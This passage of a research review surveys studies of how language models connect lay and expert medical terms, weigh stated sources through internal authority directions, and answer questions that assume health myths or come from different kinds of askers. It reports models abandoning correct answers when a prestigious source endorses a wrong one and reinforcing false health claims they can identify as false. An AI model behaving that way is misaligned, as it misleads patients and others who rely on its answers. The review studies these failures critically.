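The model was about as accurate when it relied on the ending as when it recognised the whole name. A correct answer about a drug's class is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything about that drug. Relying on the ending can also cause errors, because models sometimes attributed one drug's properties to another with the same ending. Their answers rarely mentioned that they had relied on it.

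Stems such as "-cillin" in generic names complicate any comparison with brand names. A model that identifies amoxicillin but not Amoxil might store facts about the two names separately, or it might know little about either and be relying on the stem. Names can mislead models outside this naming system too. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that models rely too heavily on names when they identify the ingredients of Chinese drugs.

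### Similarity between hidden states

If a model links two names to the same concept, its hidden states for them should be more alike than those for unrelated names. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, made this comparison for biomedical terms and their official identifiers in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the final-layer hidden states over the tokens of each term and each identifier, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two averages.

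They used 200 pairs from each of three vocabularies. Gene symbols often resemble the names they stand for, as with TP53 for "tumor protein p53". The Human Phenotype Ontology, which lists signs of disease, and the Gene Ontology, used here for parts of the cell, use arbitrary codes such as HP:0001337 for "tremor".

The average similarity between a protein's name and its own gene symbol was 0.54 (standard deviation 0.10), compared with 0.48 (standard deviation 0.08) for other symbols. This difference is statistically solid but modest. If the values follow a bell curve, a correct pair would be more similar than a random mismatched one about 68% of the time. The two vocabularies with arbitrary codes showed no difference between matched and mismatched pairs.

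This is weak evidence about ordinary expert and lay words. Gene symbols often share letters with the full names, which could account for some of the similarity, whereas "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" have no such overlap. Patients don't use codes like HP:0001337, so the lack of similarity for those codes doesn't imply that the model represents lay and expert words separately. Because Pericharla and colleagues examined only the final layer, they could have missed names that converge in the middle of the model and separate again before it predicts the next word.

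Their training experiment also suggests that resemblance matters. They fine-tuned the model on the 200 pairs from each vocabulary, then tested it on pairs not used in training. The table shows one direction for each vocabulary and the percentage of answers that training changed from wrong to right.

| Task | Pairs seen in training | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gene symbol to protein name | 48.0 | 13.9 |
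| Cell-part term to code | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Disease-sign term to code | 2.5 | 0.3 |

Training noticeably improved answers on new pairs only for the gene symbols. The net gain was 7.9 percentage points, after subtracting the 6.0% of answers that training turned from right to wrong.

The links were also stronger from protein name to symbol than from symbol to protein name. Before training, the model gave the right symbol for 73.7% of proteins, but the right protein for only 22.8% of symbols. Some of this gap probably comes from the scoring, since an exact match is harder for a long protein name than for a short symbol. A real difference would suggest that the two names don't lead equally well to one shared concept. For medical questions, a model might then get from a lay word to the expert term more easily than from the expert term to the lay word, or the reverse.

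### Expert and lay descriptions of the same image

Two benchmarks compare expert and lay language directly, but in models that process images as well as text. For *MedLayBench-V*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) took expert captions for about 80,000 medical images and replaced the technical terms with patient-friendly ones from a medical vocabulary. They then had Llama 3.1 8B turn the result into fluent sentences. Two radiologists and a lay reader checked 100 of the captions and rated them highly for accuracy.

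The researchers then tested eight models that turn images and captions into vectors and match them by similarity. The best model, BiomedCLIP, ranked the correct expert caption first for 31.1% of the 9,927 test images and the correct lay caption first for 30.7%. Results for expert and lay captions never differed by more than about one percentage point, and the vectors for the two versions of a caption had a cosine similarity of around 0.99.

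This is weaker evidence for a shared concept than it first appears, because the lay captions kept much of the original wording, including names of body parts and details such as the colour of an arrow. A model could match them to the right image without connecting "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung". Jang and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy to reveal a gap. The result also depended on the careful rewriting. When Llama simplified the captions without the medical vocabulary, the average score across the eight models fell from 11.4% for expert captions to 2.0%, partly because Llama replaced specific terms with vague ones such as "lung problem".

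These models also learn differently from text models. They are trained to place a caption's vector close to its image's vector, so an expert and a lay caption of the same X-ray share a target. A text model has no image to serve as that target. The benchmark therefore shows that a model can represent expert and lay descriptions alike, but not whether learning from text alone is enough.

The other benchmark tests writing. In *MEDLAYXPLAIN*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 33 vision-language models to describe medical images in both expert and lay language. An automatic evaluator scored the lay descriptions for clinical accuracy and readability. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 70.6 out of 100, followed by the medical model MedGemma-27B with 67.2. Most of the other medical models scored much lower, and LLaVA-Med came last with 23.9.

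A model may score low because it misread the image or failed to follow the instruction to use simple language, rather than because it represents expert and lay concepts separately. One model scored 13.8 points lower with step-by-step reasoning switched on because the reasoning used up the space for its answer. The benchmark helps show which models can write for patients, but it provides almost no evidence about how text models store knowledge.

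### How to tell the outcomes apart

A model might have a single concept of a heart attack but fail to reach it from an unfamiliar abbreviation, so wrong answers under one name do not establish that it stores knowledge separately for each name. Busigin and Pinter's probe uses early hidden states to detect whether a model has successfully assembled a word, with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.97. Researchers could use it as a partial check, excluding names that the model failed to assemble.

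For the remaining names, three experiments would give different results depending on how the model links them.

| Experiment | One shared concept | Two linked concepts | Separate stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the names' middle-layer hidden states | Nearly the same, apart from style | Closer than those of related conditions | No closer than those of related conditions |
| Teach a new fact under one name and ask about it under the other | The fact carries over fully | It carries over partly, or in one direction | It doesn't carry over |
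| Copy the hidden state of one name over the other | Answers stay the same | Some answers change | Answers change wherever the two stores differ |

The representations of "heart attack" and "heart failure" should be somewhat similar, because both terms appear in text about hearts and hospitals. If "heart attack" is just as similar to "heart failure" as it is to "myocardial infarction", then a high similarity between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" is little evidence that the model treats them as names for the same condition.

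Teaching a new fact is probably the most useful of these experiments, because it directly measures whether a correction would carry over from one name to the other. The fact should be invented, so the model can't already have learned it under the other name. It should also be specific to the condition, since a model could guess something that is true of most heart problems.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with aliases shows that facts can carry over between names when the training text links them. Ordinary text contains similar links, such as "myocardial infarction, commonly known as a heart attack". Their model had to learn each link from a definition, but a medical term and its everyday equivalent also appear in thousands of similar contexts.

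Copying hidden states would test whether the model uses the two representations in the same way, which similarity alone can't show. Some questions must be ones the model answers differently under the two names, because otherwise copying wouldn't change any answers.

### What merging would do to a folk belief

A shared concept isn't always an advantage. Suppose that 90 texts in the training data use the words "heart attack" when discussing the false belief that coughing hard can stop one, and 60 of them repeat the belief as true. Another 10 texts use "myocardial infarction", and all of them reject the belief.

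If the model stores information about the two names separately and its answers match these frequencies, it will repeat the claim 67% of the time when asked about a heart attack and never when asked about a myocardial infarction. If it merges the two names completely, it will repeat the claim 60% of the time for either name. Merging therefore slightly improves answers to the lay question but makes answers to the expert question much worse.

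The effect of merging depends on whether experts or laypeople write more about the claim. With 200 expert texts instead of 10, the merged figure would fall to 60 out of 290, or 21%, and merging would greatly improve the answer to the lay question. Experts usually write far more than laypeople about the details of a disease, but perhaps not about popular remedies they consider too implausible to discuss.

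A model might also represent the expert and lay words as the same thing but still give the expert or the folk claim depending on who seems to be speaking, as Joshi and colleagues' small models did. The expert word would then affect the answer mainly as a clue about the speaker.

If a model kept what it learned in expert terms fully separate from what it learned in lay terms, research papers and clinical guidelines would improve its answers to questions in technical language, but a patient who asked about a heart attack would get whatever people usually say about heart attacks. Corrections written for the public would still help, because they use the public's words. For example, Scripps' page on cracking your knuckles uses nearly the same phrase that a worried parent would type. The survey by deWeber and colleagues, however, is about "hand osteoarthritis", so such a model might never connect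 the survey's findings with a question about "arthritis".

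## How a stated source changes the answer

A question about cracking knuckles may come with a source, such as "my rheumatologist says", "I read on Reddit" or a page copied from a newspaper's website. These source cues, which can be words or images, identify who is making a claim. A model mostly lacks that information when it recalls a fact from its weights, so cues are a good place to look for a representation of credibility. Researchers can change only the source and measure how the hidden states and the answer change. But a model could respond strongly to sources and still use them badly, by accepting whatever a prestigious one claims.

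### A ranking of invented sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event, which the models had no prior knowledge of. The sources were also fictional, and included government agencies and newspapers in imaginary towns, people with ordinary names, and social media users with random handles. The test therefore measured preferences between types of source, unaffected by the reputation of any real newspaper.

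Models often favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. To control for this, the researchers presented every pair of tables in both orders and measured how much the sources changed the answer:

preference = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

Suppose a model gives the first table's answer a probability of 70% when neither table has a source. If that rises to 85% when the first table is attributed to a government agency and the second to a social media user, the preference for the agency is 0.15. Subtracting the 70% removes the effect of position and other features of the prompt. Models with a stronger position bias also showed weaker source preferences, so the true preferences may be larger than the measured ones.

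In the combined ranking, government agencies came first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. The order was the same for 11 models when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered". But repeating the claim from a less credible source could reverse a preference, so models might favour a widely repeated folk belief over a claim from a more credible source.

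The researchers also asked each model directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated judgement favoured the same source as the model's behaviour, but more strongly, and in 38 it favoured the other source. The stated judgements also varied less between models than the behaviour did. Models may have learned what people usually say about credibility without applying it consistently when sources conflict.

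An earlier paper, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), seems to point the other way. It paired contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web pages that argued for opposite answers. The models' answers agreed with a page more often when the researchers added an opening line stating that the text was about the question. Adding scientific references or a neutral tone made little difference and sometimes hurt. But the study left out web addresses and page headings, so it tested features of the text, not named sources. A list of references could have no effect on a model's answer even if the name of a government agency would change it. The models tested, which included Llama 2 and GPT-4, are also now old.

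### The authority vector

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) looked for the internal cause of such preferences. Models were told either that the grass is "definitely purple" or that there is "an unverified rumor" that it is purple, then asked what colour it is. A model relying on memory would answer "green", so the answer shows whether it followed the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B followed false claims like this 90% of the time with the high-authority wording and 14% of the time with the low-authority wording.

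The researchers then calculated an authority vector from prompts in which the claim was true:

authority vector = μ(high authority) − μ(low authority)

This vector is computed with Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means method at the last token of the prompt, using authority labels instead of truth labels. The claims were true under both wordings, so the vector can't simply be the difference between a true claim and a false one.

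Adding four times the vector to low-authority prompts raised the share of answers that followed the false claim from 14% to 76%. Subtracting three times the vector from high-authority prompts lowered it from 90% to 6%. A random vector of the same size had a much smaller effect. The vector also worked for different colours, so it didn't just favour one answer.

"Definitely" and "rumor" describe certainty as much as a source's standing, but the researchers also tried prompts that varied the source's credibility, the cited evidence or the degree of consensus. In both Qwen and Llama, vectors from each kind of prompt also worked on the other kinds. Changing the speaker's own confidence from "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" shifted Qwen's answers by only about one percentage point.

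Pushing a hidden state several times the usual distance can change an answer even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction. Shih and colleagues therefore exchanged naturally occurring values between matched prompts. If s is the authority vector scaled to length 1, the authority value of a hidden state h is z = s·h. For a low-authority prompt, the edited hidden state is

h′ = h + (z_high − z_low)s

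which has the authority value of the matching high-authority prompt and is otherwise unchanged. The researchers also made the opposite swap, and repeated both at eight layers.

They added the effects of the two swaps and divided the total by the original gap between the wordings. The result was 68% for Qwen2.5-7B, 56% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for OLMo-2-7B, compared with almost nothing for random directions. If each swap closed the whole gap, the score would be 200%, so one swap accounts on average for about a third of the authority effect in Qwen and 15% in OLMo. With original rates of 90% and 14%, for example, a score of 68% means that a swap moves the rate by an average of about 26 percentage points, such as from 14% to 40%. The models use this direction, but other parts of the hidden state carry most of the effect.

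The direction also depends on the subject. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction fitted on those questions scored 57%, while one fitted on colours scored 9%. For facts about states and countries, the researchers could read a prompt's authority almost perfectly using a direction from the other subject, with AUCs of at least 0.995. Yet swapping values along that direction changed the answers by less than four percentage points, whereas the authority wording itself changed them by more than 45. The researchers swapped values at only one layer at a time, so swapping at several might have a larger effect. In these results, the authority direction passes Herrmann and Levinstein's test of use within a subject but does poorly on uniformity across subjects.

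Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) found in *Context or Knowledge* that a model's report of whether its answer came from a document or from memory also depends on an internal trace. That trace concerns where the answer came from, not how credible the document was.

### Expertise without a job title

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested the effect of professional rank more directly. They gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each followed by a line saying that a person of a certain rank "thinks the answer is" one of the options. The table shows how these endorsements changed the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on medical exam questions. Without an endorsement, the model answered 54.3% of the questions correctly.

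| Endorser | Change after a correct endorsement (points) | Change after a wrong endorsement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 18.7% and the model's choices became more confident. More surprisingly, accuracy also fell, by 12.7 points, when a first-year student endorsed the *right* answer, although the paper's text describes this effect as near zero. The model may have treated a beginner's support as evidence against an answer.

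To find an expertise vector, Mammen and colleagues used a separate set of questions with correct answers written in different styles. For example, one answer describes the gene-editing tool CRISPR as a technology derived from the bacterial immune system, while another compares it to find-and-replace in a Word document. None of the answers mentions a job title. The vector is the difference of means between the most and least expert styles.

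The researchers subtracted this vector from the models' middle layers while a physician endorsed a wrong answer on another set of medical questions. Accuracy moved back towards what it was when no answer was endorsed. This suggests that models connect the way experts write with the weight they give to an expert's title. A model might then give a false claim in polished medical prose some of the weight it gives a doctor's opinion.

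But the researchers don't report a comparison with a random vector of the same size, so a general disturbance of the hidden states might explain the weaker endorsement. One of their medical examples is actually about how neural networks store features, which makes it doubtful that the vector captures *medical* expertise. Two of the same researchers also have a conflicting result. According to a later paper's summary of Joswin and colleagues (2026), activation differences for individual medical questions reproduced many of the changed answers, but a direction averaged across questions had little effect.

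### Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) examines whether following a source is just another form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. The researchers tested five families of open models and three closed models on trivia questions. In all eight models except Gemini 3.1 Pro, a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" changed between 45% and 88% of previously correct answers. In most models, the same wrong answer had less effect when a user who claimed to be a domain expert endorsed it.

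For each open model, the researchers calculated a source direction (the average hidden state with a wrong source endorsement minus the average with no endorsement) and a user direction in the same way. They removed a direction v, scaled to length 1, from a hidden state h by

h′ = h − (h·v)v

The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often three of the models followed the wrong answer.

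| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answer from source | Wrong answer from user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | user | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | user | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | user | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction did little to stop any of these models from following a source. Training a model to defer less to users could therefore leave its deference to sources mostly intact. The two effects are less separate in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did.

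The two directions were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions mostly represent the fact that somebody has endorsed an answer, and that a small remaining part represents who did. To test that part, they averaged the hidden states over the words of the cue, took the difference between source and user prompts, and removed the component the two shared. Shifting hidden states along the resulting direction, from source towards user, closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two cues' effects on the models' preference for the wrong answer. Shifting them the other way made the models follow users more.

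That experiment compared "a verified expert source" with "the user", so the speakers differed in expertise as well as in role. The direction might encode standing, with users ranking lower. The two remaining model families also don't fit the account. In OLMo-2, removing a direction for the model's assistant persona reduced deference to sources about as much as removing the source direction. In Gemma 4, the authority direction showed whether a prompt contained an endorsement but didn't reliably control whether the model followed it.

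### News brands

Real news outlets have track records that readers and models can learn about. *Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) gave vision-language models screenshots of the same news articles under eight different mastheads, asked "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" and compared each model's scores for "yes" and "no". For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" ranged from about 1% for the *National Enquirer* to 99.8% for *The New York Times*. The logo alone, without the name in text, produced a similar ranking of the outlets.

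The researchers compared this order with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that scores outlets for factual reporting. The rank correlation was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement, but with only eight outlets the confidence interval ran from 0.26 to 1.00. The model ranked the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, whereas the website puts the *Mirror* higher. Overall, the model's ranking roughly matches an outside assessment of the outlets' accuracy. However, the website's ratings are open to dispute, and the correlation can't show whether the model's ranking reflects the outlets' records or their reputations.

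To test causation, the researchers copied the hidden state at the last token from a run on a *Daily Mail* page into a run on a *National Enquirer* page with the same layout and article. Copying it in the early layers had almost no effect. The effect appeared at layer 19, where the copied state moved the credibility score 37% of the way to the *Daily Mail* page's score. In the late layers, it moved the score nearly all the way. A model from another family showed the same pattern at about the same relative depth.

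Liao and Cao also varied how well the articles cited their evidence. When the model was asked to rate credibility, a badly sourced article from a reputable outlet still got an 83% probability of "yes", compared with 27% for a well-sourced article from a disreputable outlet. Overall, the outlet had about 1.8 times as much influence as the sourcing. When asked whether an article cited named sources or records, the model answered from the article and ignored the outlet. It could therefore detect good sourcing but gave it less weight than the outlet in its credibility judgments.

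The paper describes this as deference to the brand over the evidence, but its main question was about the *news source*. A person who had seen one poor article in *The New York Times* might reasonably answer yes too. The effect persisted across five versions of the question, though its size varied.

Steering along a credibility feature reduced the gap between the scores of reputable and disreputable outlets by 41%. It also changed the scores of outlets that the researchers hadn't used to find the feature. Telling the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the gap by 89%. Other signs of authority had little effect. In the main model, a named author or an authority cited in the article had less than a tenth of the influence of the article's sourcing.

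### Whether the deference is reasonable

These experiments are good evidence that models represent a source's standing and use it. They also show models giving up correct answers because a prestigious source endorsed wrong ones, so the representation does not track whether a particular claim is accurate. This deference isn't necessarily a fault, since a patient who knows little medicine should usually accept a physician's answer, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

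Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a source that is right 90% of the time disagrees with the model. If their errors are independent, the source's answer is right with probability

0.9(1 − c) / [0.9(1 − c) + 0.1c]

where c is the model's confidence in its own answer before it sees the endorsement, assuming that this confidence is well calibrated.

| Model's confidence in its own answer | Probability that the source is right |
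|---|---|
| 60% | 86% |
| 70% | 79% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 8% |

A model that used sources well would change its answer in the first two rows and keep it in the last. To tell whether real models do this, researchers need to compare questions on which the model's initial confidence differed.

The main results don't make that comparison. Schuster and colleagues' models had no information about the fictional subjects, so relying on the source was sensible. Mammen and colleagues measured how an endorsement changed confidence but didn't control for the model's initial confidence. Their DeepSeek model got nearly half of the medical questions wrong without an endorsement, so a physician's opinion should have carried a lot of weight. Kumar and Chopra's flip rate includes only questions that the model first answered correctly. This excludes questions the model couldn't answer, but it counts low-confidence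 correct answers the same as high-confidence ones.

In Shih and colleagues' questions, uncertainty can't explain why authoritative wording made Qwen answer "purple", because a model has every reason to be confident that grass is green. But the model may treat "the grass is definitely purple" as a premise of the question, as a reader would in a story. In that case, following the prompt doesn't mean that the model has accepted the claim about real grass.

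False health beliefs make a more realistic test. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) asked four models to rate 12 health claims on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Four of the claims were clearly false, including that vaccines cause autism and that 5G signals damage DNA. The researchers then challenged the models' views, varying the stated source from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization (WHO) and the evidence from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial.

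The researchers conclude that the models were nearly immune to the clearly false claims. But their index of persuasion divides the change in rating by the product of the source's level and the evidence's level, each from 1 to 4. A two-point move towards a false claim scores 2/(4 × 4) = 0.125 if the WHO presents a randomised trial, but 2 if a Reddit user presents a pilot study, so an index near zero can hide a real change. According to the paper's appendix, when the WHO was the source, ratings of the false claims moved one to two points towards agreement on average in all four models. That could take a model from strong to mild disagreement, but not to accepting the belief. The shift may even be reasonable if the model treats the invented WHO statement as genuine.

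Qi and Lerman also compared persuasion with internal uncertainty in two of the models and found correlations of only 0.18 and 0.19. In Qwen, persuasion correlated with the gap between the model's stated confidence and the certainty implied by its answer probabilities. In Llama, it correlated with how much the spread of those probabilities changed during the challenge. Neither measures how unsure the model was at the start, so the correlations don't show whether the models deferred more when they had reason to.

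To defer to sources by the right amount, a model would need to know which ones are usually right. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the model could learn how reliable each random tag was from its record, but a prompt that cites a "verified source" or an unnamed physician gives it only a title to go on. All 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. A large circulation may go with professional editing, but a follower count is weak evidence of accuracy, and people who spread popular health myths can have many followers.

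## What this means for trusting technical answers

People who ask a chatbot a technical question usually don't cite a source and can't inspect the model's hidden states. They see only its answer to one wording of the question. A model that has learned the expert answer can still fail to give it, for instance because the question assumes the folk belief or because the asker sounds like a patient rather than a doctor. In other cases the model never learned the expert answer, so rewording the question won't produce it.

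### Questions that assume the myth

A parent who asks "How do I get my son to stop cracking his knuckles before he gets arthritis?" wants parenting advice and takes for granted that knuckle cracking causes arthritis. A helpful reply about habits and rewards would not address that claim, and the parent could reasonably take the omission as agreement.

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025) tested 15 models on questions that assume a false claim in *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*. They collected 531 real queries by searching chatbot conversations and social media for widespread, harmful false claims, and used GPT-4 to write another 2,160 from the same claims. A judge model graded each reply from 1 (accepts or reinforces the claim) to 5 (spots the claim and corrects it). On a sample of 70 queries, its grades correlated at 0.92 with the average of two human raters' grades.

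Llama-3.1-70B reinforced the false claim in 57% of its replies, GPT-4 in 37.3%, and OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15 models, in 25.8%. All the models did much better when asked directly whether the claim was true.

The models also answered multiple-choice questions about these claims and an equal number of true ones. Llama-3.1-70B answered 81.8% correctly. False claims made up half the questions, so even if all its errors (18.2% of the questions) concerned false claims, it misjudged only about 36% of them. If the queries were spread evenly over the claims, at least 57 − 36 = 21% of its replies reinforced a claim that it could identify as false.

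Ignorance probably explains some of the other failures. In the three models tested for this, replies were worse when the model was less certain about the claim, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.55. Most models also got the lowest grade on over 70% of queries about claims that first appeared in 2025, mostly after their training data ended.

A model might accept a question's false premise because it predicts what a likely speaker would say, and people who answer such questions often share the premise. Training chat models to be agreeable could have the same effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Training can also make models better at catching false premises. Tulu 3, whose training included questions with false premises, detected and corrected more of the false claims than the Llama 3.1 model it was built on.

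Two remedies partly worked. One had the model first check the query for misinformation, then gave it a warning if it found any. The other gave the model a summary of web search results. Neither made the models reject true premises indiscriminately, but more than half of the replies still got one of the two lowest grades. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current systems may do better.

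### The same case in three voices

For *Curbside Chatbots*, researchers wrote 19 mental-health cases, each in three voices: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a relative, and a patient describing their own symptoms. They sent the cases to 41 models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, and collected 35,055 replies.

One case concerned binge-eating disorder, for which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved only one medicine, lisdexamfetamine. The table shows how often the models recommended it.

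| Question | To clinicians | To caregivers | To patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you recommend? | 92% | 36% | 18% |
| Are there any medications you would recommend? | 91% | 83% | 79% |

Most models therefore could give patients this answer, but usually did so only when the question asked about medication. In a separate test, 29 of the models rated possible treatments for each case from −3 to +3. Twenty of them had never recommended lisdexamfetamine to the patient when asked the open question, but they gave it an average rating of +2.2 for the same patient.

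Leaving out lisdexamfetamine may be sensible. It is a stimulant, and the models rated it below zero for bulimia, anorexia and bipolar disorder. People can lose control of their eating in conditions other than binge-eating disorder, and a few lines typed by a patient may not be enough to tell these conditions apart. The researchers chose not to set correct answers because experts disagree about many of the treatments. Their results therefore show that advice differs between audiences, but not which audience gets better advice.

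The clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that involved a disorder, while the caregiver's named it in six and the patient's in seven. To separate the effect of who is speaking from the effect of naming the diagnosis, researchers could add a clinician who lists only symptoms and a patient who names the diagnosis.

The audit's figures on brand names are exploratory, since they come from searching the replies for the exact names of three drugs. Among replies that named aripiprazole, the brand name Abilify appeared in 13% of those to clinicians and 37% of those to patients. For lisdexamfetamine, the brand name Vyvanse appeared in 67% of replies to clinicians and 85% of those to patients, and a third of the mentions to patients and caregivers gave the brand name alone. The audit doesn't show whether this reflects marketing or an attempt to use familiar words. A patient who repeats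 only the brand name in a follow-up question may get a different answer, because what a model recalls can depend on the name used.

The patient's version also had misspellings and run-on sentences, which might affect the advice on their own. *Curbside Chatbots* cites earlier experiments in which tone and syntax changed treatment recommendations, but the changed recommendations weren't necessarily less accurate.

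In a larger study of wording, *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) analysed 369,837 queries to GPT-4o, mostly about general knowledge. For each query, they generated six paraphrases and estimated how many of the model's answers were wrong. Queries that lacked specific detail had 2.4 times the odds of falling into a higher risk category, and those with complicated clauses had 1.8 times the odds. Rare words raised the odds by only a tenth, and specialised subject matter made almost no difference overall, though its effect varied between datasets.

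This suggests that vague questions are riskier than plainly worded ones. Asking "Is this pill bad for me?" may lead to more errors than writing "blood thinner" instead of "anticoagulant". But the study is correlational and tested only one older model, so it can't establish how everyday wording affects the accuracy of medical answers.

### Reporting what someone believes

A model that takes notes for a doctor may need to record that a patient believes something false. The correct note depends on what the patient believes, not the medical facts. Taking such notes tests whether a model can separate what someone believes from what is true in its answers.

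*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that includes questions about whether someone holds a belief, even a false one. In one example, a user says they believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, then asks whether they believe it. The correct answer is yes, whether or not knuckle cracking causes arthritis. Models scored 54.4% on questions about the user's own false beliefs and 80.7% on questions about other people's false beliefs.

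The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when the user's belief was true to 64.4% when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Lack of factual knowledge was not the main problem, since the most recent models in the study were more than 90% reliable at judging whether statements were true or false, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*.

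James Zou, who led the study with Mirac Suzgun, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe people use. ChatGPT explains that the 10% figure is a myth but doesn't acknowledge that the user believes it.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated this test with ten open models, including four from the Qwen 3.5 family, and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was about 14 points higher for false claims.

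Nguyen and Salim argue that the models mistakenly check whether a claim is true when the question is only about whether the user believes it. When the models checked the facts in their written reasoning, their accuracy on false claims was 25.1%, compared with 75.8% when they reasoned in other ways. To test whether fact-checking causes the errors, the researchers added instructions that required or forbade it. The table gives the accuracy on false claims.

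| How the user expressed the belief | No added instruction | Must fact-check | Must not fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose or am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

Adding one sentence of instruction improved the scores in every row, so the models seem able to report a false belief when they understand the task. But the correct answer was always yes, so some of the gain could have come from the instruction making the models more agreeable.

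A further experiment controlled for this by reducing the model's attention to the claim while it answered. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy in confirming false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while accuracy in judging the same claims false fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models showed little or no consistent benefit.

Guo and colleagues found nearly the opposite failure. The models they tested often let a false premise pass without comment, while models in the KaBLE tests correct a claim when users ask only about their own beliefs. Models may be more likely to check a belief that a user states openly than one implied in a request for advice. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different claims and mostly different models. Nguyen and Salim tested only open models, and closed models may behave differently.

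### Users who doubt the experts

A user may also openly reject the expert position. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) then retreat from the scientific consensus on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The paper reports 135,000 responses, although its stated breakdown of three models, three subjects and 22,500 conditions would give 202,500.

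Cheon asked each question with a neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical remark, then measured how often the replies used phrases that assert the consensus. On climate, Llama's score nearly tripled, from 0.066 after neutral remarks to 0.185 after strongly sceptical ones. Qwen's rose by 0.054 and Mistral's barely changed. A judge comparing pairs of Llama's replies found the reply to the sceptic more assertive 63.6% of the time. Concerned remarks had almost no effect, so Llama was responding specifically to doubt.

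Llama was less consistent on vaccines. When the user was sceptical, its score for correcting vaccine myths fell by 0.050, while its score for climate myths rose by 0.133. Cheon treats this as the most consequential result because bad vaccine advice can do harm. But the scores count assertive phrases, so a lower score doesn't mean Llama endorsed the myths, and Qwen showed no similar drop on vaccines.

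Over five turns of growing pressure about climate, Llama became less firm in stating the facts but firmer in correcting myths. Cheon tested only a modest number of items this way.

Cheon's linear probes classified prompts as neutral or strongly sceptical with 100% accuracy in Llama and Qwen, but only 72% in Mistral. These probes detect the user's doubt, not whether experts accept the claim. The neutral and sceptical prompts contained the same questions, so information about expert acceptance would not help a probe separate the two groups. The sceptical remark was also in the prompt, which makes the perfect scores less surprising. The results do suggest that Mistral may have seemed steady because it represented the doubt only weakly.

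To test whether this signal affects the answer, Cheon copied Llama's hidden state from a neutral run into a sceptical one. This restored the neutral behaviour in half the items, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the layer Cheon identified makes Llama more assertive. It also involved a general measure of the user's attitude, not the authority directions that change which claim a model follows.

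### Gaps in the expert record

A model trained on expert writing can still lack the expert answer. Every medicine has indications, the conditions it treats, and contraindications, the conditions that make it dangerous. For example, people with the muscle disease myasthenia gravis should not take the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. Patients need to know both, but general medical writing covers them unevenly.

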